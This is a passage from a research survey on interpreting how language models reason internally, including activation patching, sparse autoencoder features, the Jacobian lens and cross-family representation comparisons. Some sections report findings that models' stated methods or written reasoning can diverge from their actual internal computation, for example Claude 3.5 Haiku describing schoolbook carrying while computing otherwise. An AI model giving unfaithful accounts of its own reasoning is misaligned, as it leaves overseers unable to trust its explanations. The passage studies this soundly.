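Other researchers have patched activations in several model families, but without a written trace. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on logic problems. One prompt states that A is true, B is false and C is "not A or not B", which makes C true. A second prompt makes B true, and therefore C false. The researchers inserted activations from the first run into the second, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back towards "true".

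In all four models, the facts mattered mainly in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. Llama and Mistral handled the facts and the expression earlier than Qwen3 did. The order of the stages therefore generalised better than the layers where they occurred.

But Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs in which a model had answered both prompts correctly. When the facts came first, Llama did so for 38.4% of pairs and Mistral for 35.1%. A model that guessed each answer independently would get both right 25% of the time, so many of these pairs may be lucky guesses. The study also illustrates how an experiment's design can prevent patching from finding anything. If two prompts are identical up to a certain token, their activations are too, so swapping activations from before that token can't change the answer.

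### Where in the trace errors matter

Despite its title, the study by Ye and colleagues does not patch activations. It changes the text of one step, deletes all later steps, and measures how much the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. For each version, the researchers compute a margin like the one above and divide it by a constant for the model, so that models with different score ranges are easier to compare. Their measure is

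NLDD = 100 × (margin with the full trace − margin with the altered trace) / |margin with the full trace|.

If replacing 102 with 112 reduces the margin from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A score near zero means the change made little difference, and a negative score means it made the model more confident.

On GSM8K, the average scores were 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, which has chains of invented categories such as "every wumpus is a zumpus", DeepSeek scored 84.3, Llama 20.6 and Gemma −52.5. Ye and colleagues infer that Gemma had already computed the answer and that the trace interfered. They may be right, but the altered trace was also shorter, so Gemma's confidence may have risen because of the deleted steps rather than the error.

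Differences between tokenizers complicate the comparison on GSM8K because the score uses only the first token of an answer. In Gemma 2, both 107 and 117 begin with the token "1", so the score could miss a switch between them that it would detect in Llama.

The study mainly claims that all three models have a "reasoning horizon", a point 70 to 85% of the way through the trace after which further steps contribute little. The horizon is the step at which an error reduces confidence most. For GSM8K, this was step 5 or 6 of 8, depending on the model, and for the brackets it was step 9 or 11 of 12. The models differed widely on PrOntoQA, where the horizon was step 11 of 16 in Gemma but the last step in Llama and DeepSeek, so no steps came after it in those two models. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that a low score can mean either that a step had little influence or that the earlier steps were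 already enough. These results are therefore weak evidence that the three models share a horizon.

### Features that respond to words or style

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can find features to investigate without choosing a value in advance. They usually run a model on reasoning traces and on ordinary text, then pick the features that are much more active on the traces. But traces also contain more phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" than ordinary text does. A feature that is active on "Let me check: 17 × 6 = 102" may be responding to the phrase rather than to the checking of the product, and might be just as active on "Let me check the oven".

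Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this in six open-weight models:

1. They picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text.
2. They inserted a few of the words that activated each feature most into ordinary text. If the feature became active, words alone were enough to trigger it.
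3. For features that passed this test, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detected. It then wrote text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning passages so that the feature should stay silent.

Text without reasoning counted against a feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original traces. A paraphrase counted against the feature if it produced less than 5% of that maximum.

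In Llama-3.1-8B, inserted words activated 83 of the 100 candidate features from a set of mathematics traces, and 67 of the 100 from a more general set. Ma and colleagues put 37 of the remaining features through the third step, and none passed. Gemini's verdict was high-confidence for 30 of them. The features typically responded to conversational phrases, formal writing, announcements of a plan or technical vocabulary. No feature passed in Gemma 2, Gemma 3 or a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 either.

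Ma and colleagues also explain mathematically why sparse autoencoders might favour such phrases. They write an activation as h = a·v₁ + b·g, where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is the part of the reasoning that varies between traces and is spread over many directions. Training applies a penalty of strength λ to feature activations to keep most of them at zero. In the idealised version, this reduces each activation by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero.

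Suppose a = b = 1, g is spread over 100 directions, and λ/2 = 0.2. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, but the other 100 components have a typical size of 0.1, so most of them disappear. By the theorem, at most 5.4% of the varying part's energy (its squared length) survives on average, compared with 64% of the cue's. A sparse autoencoder can therefore pick up the word "wait" and lose most of the accompanying reasoning, even if its dictionary contains all the right directions.

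The negative result is consistent, but it applies only to single features. Information about reasoning may be spread over many features. A feature may also respond both to a kind of reasoning and to the words that usually express it, and it would then fail the test. Because no feature passed in any model, it is hard to tell how often the procedure would reject a genuine reasoning feature. The models also read 64-token excerpts instead of solving problems themselves, so the candidates might not have included features that are active only while a model is solving a problem.

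### Tracing influence from feature to feature

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another on a single prompt. To make one, researchers describe the activations as features, estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones and to the output, and draw the strongest links. For the running example, a graph could link features for 17 and 6 to a feature for 102, and that feature to the answer 107. It could also show a route to 107 that does not involve 102.

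Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a route of this second kind to add numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two pathways in the model, one for the rough size of a result and one for its last digit, using the sum 36 + 59. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

The model's description clearly disagrees with its computation, which shows that a model's account of its own method can be wrong. But the model gave this description after the answer, so the description could not have helped produce the answer. In a trace, "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" would come before the answer, and the model could use it to continue the calculation. The example does not show whether the model would still use the two pathways after writing out the carrying method.

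*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to traces. It builds a graph for each step that a Llama model writes and trains a classifier to predict from the graph's structure whether the step is correct. The graphs of wrong steps differed from those of correct ones, but the differences depended heavily on the type of task. A classifier trained on arithmetic errors may therefore be of little use for detecting logic errors, even within the same model.

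Explanations based on attribution graphs also depend on correct feature labels. If a feature labelled "checking the product" really responds to the word "check", the graph will accurately show that the feature influenced the answer, but the explanation will be wrong. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so a general claim about how a model multiplies requires many graphs.

### Turning activations into words

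Some methods translate activations into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which converts them directly into next-token predictions. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues used it to find intermediate values in Llama. It works less well in early layers, which represent information differently from the last layer.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic correct for this difference in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens, works out which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change to the activation h_ℓ at position t would change the final-layer activation at that position and every later one. They then average the result over 1,000 prompts:

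J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to say "spider" from the activation's role in one particular sentence.

In a test very similar to the running example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it answered 49 without writing any steps. The value 21 reached the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Patching confirmed that these were the depths at which the values mattered. If the model had written "4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42, 42 + 7 = 49", the steps would have matched the values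 inside the network and their order.

Text and activations can also be unrelated. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to calculate 3² − 2 without writing it down while copying a sentence about an old painting. The output showed no sign of the calculation, but in the middle of the word "crookedly", the readout contained "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet questions without an obvious right answer and made it begin its answer with the option it had rejected earlier. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the readout, but Sonnet still argued for that option in 88% of cases.

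### When a readable value makes no difference

Researchers can also use the Jacobian lens to replace one concept with another. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" makes "spider" appear in the readout, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

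The same technique gives the best demonstration that a model can represent a value without using it. The researchers showed Sonnet a passage in Spanish and gave it one of four tasks. In all four, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often. They then replaced it with "French":

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
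| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for eight passages. A probe for the language would presumably have succeeded in every task, but changing the activations it read would have mattered in only two. The model must have used other information about the language to continue the passage. If a probe finds 102 while a model is writing "17 × 6 = 102", the probe might likewise be reading a value that the model could report if asked, while a different part of the network produces the next token.

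Gurnee and colleagues also trained ordinary probes to detect the unspoken step in 90 two-step questions, and split each probe's direction into two parts. The part that matched the Jacobian lens accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the first part. Most of what the probes found therefore did little to determine the answer.

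Pan and colleagues describe two related studies of older models. In one, LLaMA-2 models answering two-step questions reliably recalled the fact that links the steps, but often failed to apply it in the second step. The other used Patchscopes, a method in which a model puts its own activations into words. When a model could go straight from the subject of a question to the answer through a learned association, the linking fact did not appear in its activations. The models did much worse once the researchers removed questions with such shortcuts, so the missing fact was evidence that the models had been relying on them.

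Writing the steps down seems to let a model use the text as memory and keep less in its activations. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions at each position, Sonnet's direct answers to GSM8K problems deteriorated much more than its answers with a trace. A readout may therefore contain fewer intermediate values when a trace is present, so their absence is not evidence that the trace is false.

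The Jacobian lens works particularly poorly for numbers. In tests with countries, months, animals and number words, swapping one item for another worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which appeared only weakly in the readout. The models may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them in directions that do not match the number tokens. The lens's readout is also limited to single tokens, so it cannot show 102 directly in a model that splits numbers into digits. At some positions, people cannot make sense of the readout. Other methods produce whole sentences about an activation, but they require more computation and their output is more likely to include made-up details.

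### Which models researchers can examine

The method by Ye and colleagues alters text and needs only the model's output scores. All the other methods require access to activations, so outside researchers can use them only on open-weight models, while developers can also use them on their own closed models.

| Method | Models | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Reading activations |
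| Patching from a trace | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reading and changing activations |
| Patching without a trace | Qwen3-8B and 14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Reading and changing activations |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama-3.1-8B, distilled Llama-8B | Activations and a dictionary for that model and layer |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a Llama model | Weights and feature dictionaries |
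| Jacobian lens | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, several open models | Weights, to calculate the effect of small changes |

The Jacobian lens is the only one of these methods that researchers have used on recent large models from several developers. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating that paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, and Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page offers the method for models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families.

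The lens worked less well on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. In *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, it at first did not win its comparison in any of 11 layers. After a change that kept only 1% of the fitted matrix, it won in seven, but only because it predicted commas, spaces and other common filler almost everywhere. A later change to the fitting procedure considerably improved the results in early layers.

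Ma and colleagues applied one method to six models, but all six belong to the Gemma line or are based on Llama. Each model also had its own dictionary, so they could compare how many features passed in each model but could not tell whether two models had the same feature.

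## Comparing internal representations between model families

Researchers compare the activations of different model families by scoring how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, by matching features after training, or by training one feature dictionary on several networks. The results seem to conflict. A large study of similarity scores concluded that models process questions similarly but produce answers differently, while a recent study using a shared dictionary found largely the same features in four families, even in late layers.

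### How CKA compares two networks

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing representations between networks. Llama and Gemma can process the same questions, and each will represent some of them as more alike than others. CKA compares these patterns of similarity. It can therefore be used even though the seventh number in Llama's activations has no particular relation to the seventh number in Gemma's, and even if the models have different widths (the number of values in each activation vector).

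Let X be a table of model A's activations with one row per question, and Y the same for model B, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two arrangements match and 0 if they are unrelated.

CKA can be calculated by hand for four questions: a sum in English, the same sum in French, a geography question in English and the same one in French. Model A represents the topic of each question with one number, (1, 1, −1, −1). Model B has the same number and a second one for the language, (1, −1, 1, −1). If X contains model A's numbers and Y contains model B's, YᵀX has entries 4 and 0, so the numerator of CKA is 4² + 0² = 16. The denominator is 4 × √(4² + 4²) ≈ 22.6, so CKA is 0.71. A model that encoded only the language would score 0 against model A.

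CKA is unaffected by rotations and changes in overall scale, but it depends on the relative size of different directions. Suppose two models both encode topic and language, but topic is ten times as large as language in one and the reverse is true in the other. Their CKA is only 0.02, although they encode the same two things. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they found that large directions tend to be consistent between networks, and they proved that a measure without it cannot distinguish networks once the width reaches the number of inputs.

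CKA also doesn't measure how later layers use the activations. A low-variance direction barely affects the score, even if it encodes 102 and later layers cannot compute 107 without it.

### Unrelated activations can score 0.9

The standard version of CKA is too high when there are few inputs and many dimensions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation of the score for two unrelated tables of random numbers, which simplifies to P / (P + n + 1) when both tables have n rows and P columns. With 201 questions and a width of 2,048, the score is about 0.91. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their scores are usually less inflated, but a raw CKA of 0.9 is still hard to interpret without a baseline.

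Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, obtain a baseline by shuffling the rows of one model's table of activations, so that they no longer match the inputs in the other model's table. They repeat this 200 times and take τ, the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The calibrated score is (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if that is negative. For example, if the raw score were 0.875 and τ were 0.80, the calibrated score would be 0.375. They apply the same correction to the best match among all pairs of layers, because deeper networks have more pairs and so more chances of a high score.

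They then retested the hypothesis that representations converge as models improve, using 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. CKA rose with the language model's ability before calibration (a correlation of 0.86), but after calibration the correlation fell to 0.45 and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a different measure, which counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Better models therefore seem to be more alike in which inputs they represent as close together, but not in the distances between them. Two language models trained on similar text may well have more similar representations than these pairs did.

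### Sixteen language models and 800 problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, used CKA to compare 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. The problems came in equal numbers from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (commonsense completions). Usama and Chang recorded the activations in every layer at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. The main results are averages over the 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models, while Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B served as a check at larger scale.

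The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. With the two largest models, the figures were 0.901 and 0.839. One would expect the opposite if models converge by representing the world correctly.

The gap was 0.110 in science, 0.084 on misconceptions and a negligible 0.007 on commonsense completions. It reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, but they acknowledge forming this explanation after seeing the result.

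Group size might also explain some of this, because smaller groups inflate CKA more. If few science questions were hard for most models and few mathematics problems were easy, the smaller group would score higher in both subjects. But group size cannot explain the result of a further test with four base models, which had not had instruction training. The easy group was smaller in that test (100 problems against 173) but still had the lower CKA score (0.827 against 0.962). The nearest-neighbour measure, which is much less prone to inflation, also showed more overlap on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584). The overlap expected by chance would be a few hundredths.

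Usama and Chang propose that hard questions spread a model's attention more evenly over the input, so different models gather similar information. In six models, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved, with an average correlation of −0.43 between the spread and the number of models that solved the problem. They did not test whether the spread causes the similarity between models. Longer questions would also spread attention over more tokens, regardless of difficulty.

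### Layers before and after the "decision"

Usama and Chang also found that representations were less similar between models in later layers. For each model, they identified the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before this point ("pre-decision") and 0.274 in the rest ("post-decision"). The drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs.

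The probe detects only whether the model is likely to be right, which it could do by recognising an easy question, so it does not show that the model settles on an answer at this layer, as the names suggest. All the layers process the same token in the same pass through the network, so the result does not compare reading a question with writing out a solution. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because another analysis in the study gives a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

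The study also tested whether models share information about correctness and whether they use it. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another model would be correct with 66% accuracy, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). The probe beat that baseline in 78 of the 91 pairs. The models differ in width, and Usama and Chang do not explain how they applied a probe trained on one model to another.

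Usama and Chang then removed from each model's activations the directions that the probe relied on most. This changed 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved. Because this set was so small, they repeated the test on problems that at least ten models had solved, and 5.5% of answers changed. They infer that models share information about correctness without using it.

The ablation provides little evidence about whether models share, or use, a representation of the intermediate value 102 when computing 17 × 6 + 5. It removes information that predicts whether an answer will be right, which is different from the information that produces the answer. A model could lose everything that predicts whether it will get this sum right and still compute 107.

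### Does reading generalise and reasoning not?

Based on these results, Usama and Chang expect findings about input processing to hold across architectures, but findings about reasoning circuits in late layers to transfer poorly. One of their examples of input processing is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

CKA gives little support for the optimistic half of this conclusion. Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while the trained models averaged 0.612. The untrained networks also shared more nearest neighbours (0.592 against 0.435). They cannot have learned induction heads, yet their average CKA is almost as high as the 0.875 taken as evidence that findings about such heads will transfer. Much of the similarity probably comes from giving the same text to similarly built networks.

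The CKA of the models' embedding layers, where tokens first become vectors, is 0.000. Usama and Chang attribute this to the different tokenizers. But a standard CKA that low is unlikely with 800 varied inputs and thousands of dimensions. A simpler explanation is that every prompt ended with the same token, which would leave no differences between questions to compare at that layer.

A more basic problem with the pessimistic half is that Usama and Chang recorded no activations while the models were writing their reasoning. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) compared activations before and after the chain of thought and found an extremely low correlation between them. The final answer was also largely independent of the earlier activations. The similarity between two models at the end of the question may therefore rise or fall as they write. When Usama and Chang used a prompt that asked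 for a chain of thought, the gap between earlier and later layers shrank from 0.60 to 0.52, but they still recorded the activations before the first written step.

A low CKA in late layers does not necessarily mean that models reason differently. These layers prepare the next token, and models with different vocabularies may have to arrange their activations differently to do so. Successful models looked more alike in mathematics, which is also the subject most like the multi-step sums in this report. Usama and Chang show that a high similarity score does not establish shared reasoning, but they leave open whether reasoning circuits differ.

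### Matching features in a transformer and Mamba

Comparing individual features gives more specific evidence. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a state-space model. Both models used the same tokenizer and learned from the same text, so they differed mainly in architecture.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder after every layer of both models, with 24,576 features each, and ran a million tokens of web text through them. For each feature in Pythia, they then searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The best match had an average correlation of 0.74. To judge this figure, they repeated the search in two easier settings:

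| Where they searched for a match | Average correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia, trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Another set of dictionaries for the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore reduced feature similarity only slightly more than retraining the same model did. The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, and so twice as many features to choose from. Individual neurons, however, showed almost no similarity between the two models.

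The features that matched best were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a digit, a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when the matched features seemed to share a theme, because they responded most strongly to different examples of it. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) avoids this problem by recording only whether a feature is active on a token, not how strongly. Explanations of reasoning depend on the complex features, and a high average correlation that comes mostly from digits and commas is weak evidence that those features match.

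Wang and colleagues also looked for a shared circuit. If a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and later the word "Ada", a transformer can predict "Lovelace" with two attention heads. One records at "Lovelace" that the previous word was "Ada", and the other looks for that record when "Ada" appears again. Mamba has no attention heads, but patching showed that a small convolution in its layer 17, which mixes neighbouring tokens, combines "Ada" and "Lovelace" and stores the pair in the layer's running summary. It does so one token late, at the word after "Lovelace". The later "Ada" then retrieves the stored pair.

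The two models thus use the same algorithm with different components and slightly different timing. This shared algorithm is better evidence than CKA that some findings about reading text hold across architectures. It also shows that an explanation based on attention heads can fail to transfer between models that use the same algorithm.

### Dictionaries that cover two models

When features are matched after training, the two dictionaries may divide up the same activations differently. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several models. It turns their activations on the same text into a single list of active features, then reconstructs each model's activations using a separate set of directions. If a feature's direction has length 3 in model A and length 1 in model B, A's share of the total length is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. A value near 0.5 suggests that the models share the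 feature, and a value near 1 suggests that it is specific to A.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use crosscoders on models from different families. It compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. An ordinary crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations, so it tends to learn features that help with both. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model alone. Among these, they found a Qwen feature that controls alignment with Chinese government narratives, a Llama feature for claims of American superiority, and a GPT-OSS feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

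Crosscoders' tendency to favour shared features matters when researchers use them as evidence that models are alike. In an artificial test where Jiralerspong and Bricken knew which concepts belonged to only one model, ordinary crosscoders missed more of these concepts than the modified version did, but the modified version also raised more false alarms. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes the opposite error, in which a common penalty used to keep features inactive can make shared features look specific to one model. The proportion of shared features that a crosscoder finds therefore depends partly on how researchers train it.

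In one test that did not depend on this proportion, they took a steering vector for flattery, found in Llama by other methods, translated it into Qwen's activations through the shared features, and added it to Qwen. Qwen then became flattering in much the same way as Llama. This suggests that the shared features correspond meaningfully between the two models, at least for this trait.

### SharedSAE: one dictionary for four families

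A crosscoder normally needs the activations of all its models at once, which makes it awkward to use on a single model. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, built a dictionary that works with one model at a time. They trained it on four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Training has five steps:

1. **Align the text.** Each model splits the same passage into its own tokens. The software extends a window in each token sequence until all the windows contain the same text, then takes each model's activation at the end of its window. For "102", Llama's window may hold one token while Gemma's holds three digits.
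2. **Encode.** Each model has its own encoder, which converts its activation into a strength for each of 32,768 numbered features.
3. **Select features together.** The software scales each model's list of strengths to the same length, adds the lists and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. These are the active features for all four models, but each model keeps its own strengths.
4. **Sometimes let one model select alone.** In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model picks the 128 features. This prepares the dictionary for use with a single model.
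5. **Decode.** Each model has its own decoder, which reconstructs the model's activation from its feature strengths. It also has to reconstruct that activation from the other models' strengths, after rescaling them. This pushes feature 500, say, to have the same role in every model.

The scaling in step 3 matters because typical activations in these models differ in size by a factor of up to about a thousand. Suppose three features have strengths (8, 6, 0) in model A and (0, 300, 400) in model B. Adding these gives (8, 306, 400), so the third feature wins because of B alone. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length first gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). These add up to (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), so the winner is the second feature, which both models have. When Ognev and colleagues left out the scaling, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote.

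The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the four models' activations on average, while a dedicated dictionary for each model explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much. Replacing the real activations with its reconstructions also preserved the models' next-token predictions almost as well as using the dedicated dictionaries' reconstructions.

### How much of the sharing comes from the training

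High agreement is unsurprising when the software makes all the models use the same features, so selecting each model's 128 features separately is a more informative test. On average, 59 of the same features were then selected for all four models, compared with about three expected by chance. These shared features alone still explained 72.5% of the variance. The median correlation between models in the strength of a given feature was 0.79, compared with 0.43 for the best matches between separately trained dictionaries.

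Training still rewards some of this agreement, because each model's feature strengths have to help reconstruct the others' activations. When Ognev and colleagues removed this requirement in an earlier, smaller version, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and one model's features became almost useless for reconstructing another's activations. The models may well have much in common without this requirement, but the requirement makes their features interchangeable.

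Training does not reward a feature for having the same meaning in every model, so the labels are a more independent test. Ognev and colleagues had software generate a label for each feature and score how clearly the label identified it. For 17.2% of the features, one shared label reached a clarity of at least 0.9 out of 1 in at least one model. When they tested these labels on all four models, the average clarity was 0.85. These labels therefore transfer well, but most features did not have a clear label. This problem is common, since only 4 to 10% of labels reached the same threshold in the dedicated dictionaries.

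The features' effects were less similar across models. Labels that were clear in one model tended to be clear in another (a correlation of about 0.92), but scores for how well a feature's label matched its effect on the output correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. Two further scores, which relate a feature to the model's input and to its output, correlated at 0.52 and 0.48. In a set of examples, however, steering the same feature shifted all four models towards the same concept. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the computation each model performs with the shared features is partly specific to that model.

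### Attaching a new model

To add another model, Ognev and colleagues keep the existing features and labels fixed and train only an encoder and a decoder for the new model. For each piece of text, the original models select the active features, and the new model learns to use the same ones. In half of the training steps, the new model selects the features alone. Adding a model this way took about an hour or less on a single GPU.

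| Model attached | What was new to the dictionary | Variance explained, relative to the model's own dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the original four, left out in turn | The family | 98% on average |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | The developer | 101% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Instruction training | 101% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Three of every four blocks use linear attention | 97% |

Qwen3.5-2B provides the test on a different architecture. Its linear attention keeps a running summary of earlier text, much as a state-space model does, and only every fourth block attends to all earlier tokens. Training the new model to select features alone was essential. Without this training, the figure for Qwen3.5 was 43%, because the model had learned to use the features but not to select them.

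Ognev and colleagues also examined six features closely and found that the attached models responded to the same text as the original four. This is good evidence that features for ordinary text are not specific to one family or to pure transformers. But nobody has attached a model without any ordinary attention, such as Mamba. A newly trained decoder can also compensate for many differences between models, so good reconstruction does not show that the attached model uses the features in the same way.

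### Why both results can be true

Ognev and colleagues took their activations about 85% of the way through each network, roughly where Usama and Chang's results would suggest that models have little in common. In an earlier version, the features were somewhat more interchangeable halfway through, where one model's features explained 65% of the variance in another's activations, compared with 60% at the later depth. This difference is in the direction that Usama and Chang's results would suggest, but it is far smaller than their drop in CKA from 0.875 to 0.274.

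The two methods define similarity differently. CKA gave a score of 0.02 to two models that both encode topic and language but give them different weights. SharedSAE would count both features as shared, because each model has its own decoder, which can scale any feature. The two studies also used different text. Ognev and colleagues averaged over at least 20,000 positions throughout educational web pages, where many features concern words and topics. Usama and Chang looked only at the last token of each problem, just before the model answers.

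The two papers' findings agree more closely on how models use the information they share. SharedSAE's features had only moderately similar effects in different models, which fits Usama and Chang's warning that shared information need not play the same role in every model.

Neither study establishes whether models share a procedure for reasoning. For example, all four models in SharedSAE might have a feature for numbers slightly above 100, with the same label in each. It would be active whenever "102" appears in the text, even in a street address. One model might use it to add 5 to 102, while another might get 107 by combining the sum's approximate size with its last digit. Their dictionary would look the same if both models used the same method.

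### An experiment on traces

The missing experiment is to train a dictionary shared between model families on reasoning traces, then test how the models use its features. Existing studies have done parts of this. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained crosscoders on 200 million tokens each of DeepSeek-R1's traces and general text. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) used a crosscoder to study what leads to the word "wait" in traces, but compared a distilled Llama model only with its base model. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared reasoning models from two families, but trained their crosscoder on web pages and chats.

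*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closest to following several families through a trace. It used a block-stacking puzzle in which the actions have misleading names. As QwQ-32B reasoned, its activations for an action moved towards an average over several versions of the puzzle with different names, so they depended less on the name. Similar changes occurred in a Qwen model, a Llama-based Nemotron model and two Seed-OSS models from ByteDance. Part of the trend may come from the method, since the average was taken from activations 7,000 tokens into the trace, and later activations would tend to resemble it more anyway. The study also compared each model only with itself, so it doesn't show whether the models arrive at the same representation.

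For sums such as 17 × 6 + 5, a fuller experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose reasoning models from several families that learned by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, so that a shared teacher cannot explain a match. Include one with a different architecture.
2. Collect traces from every model and run each trace through all of them. A shared dictionary needs identical text, but a model may process another's trace differently from its own, so the analysis should keep the two cases apart.
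3. Train the dictionary on these traces and on ordinary text, at several depths.
4. Look for a feature that encodes 102 just before the text contains it, at "17 × 6 =". Check that particular words alone do not activate the feature, and compare the results with those for shuffled text and untrained networks.
5. In each model, replace this feature with the one for 119, the product of 17 and 7, and let the model continue. If the model uses the feature, it should write 119 and then 124.

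Finding that the swap worked at the same step in every family would be much stronger evidence for a shared procedure than matching labels or a high CKA score. If every model had the feature but the swap worked in only some of them, the models would share a representation but use it differently. The swap would also have to leave unrelated answers unchanged, because otherwise its effect might come from disrupting the model in general.

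Comparisons over whole traces also need to control for trace length. Otherwise, two families could appear to reason differently just because one writes more. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found that length strongly affects measurements of how activations change along a trace. After they corrected for it, reasoning models still differed from comparable instruction-tuned models, most clearly on programming problems.

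## Finding and inducing the same reasoning behaviours in several models

A shared dictionary can show that two models encode the same quantity, but researchers have to change the activations to find out whether it affects the reasoning. One way is to look for a direction that makes a model do something recognisable in its trace. A common target is backtracking, in which the model abandons its current approach and tries another. Studies of this kind have produced three results that are easy to confuse:

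| Result | What the researchers do | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shared recipe | Extract a separate vector from each model and use it in that model | Each model has some direction that controls the behaviour |
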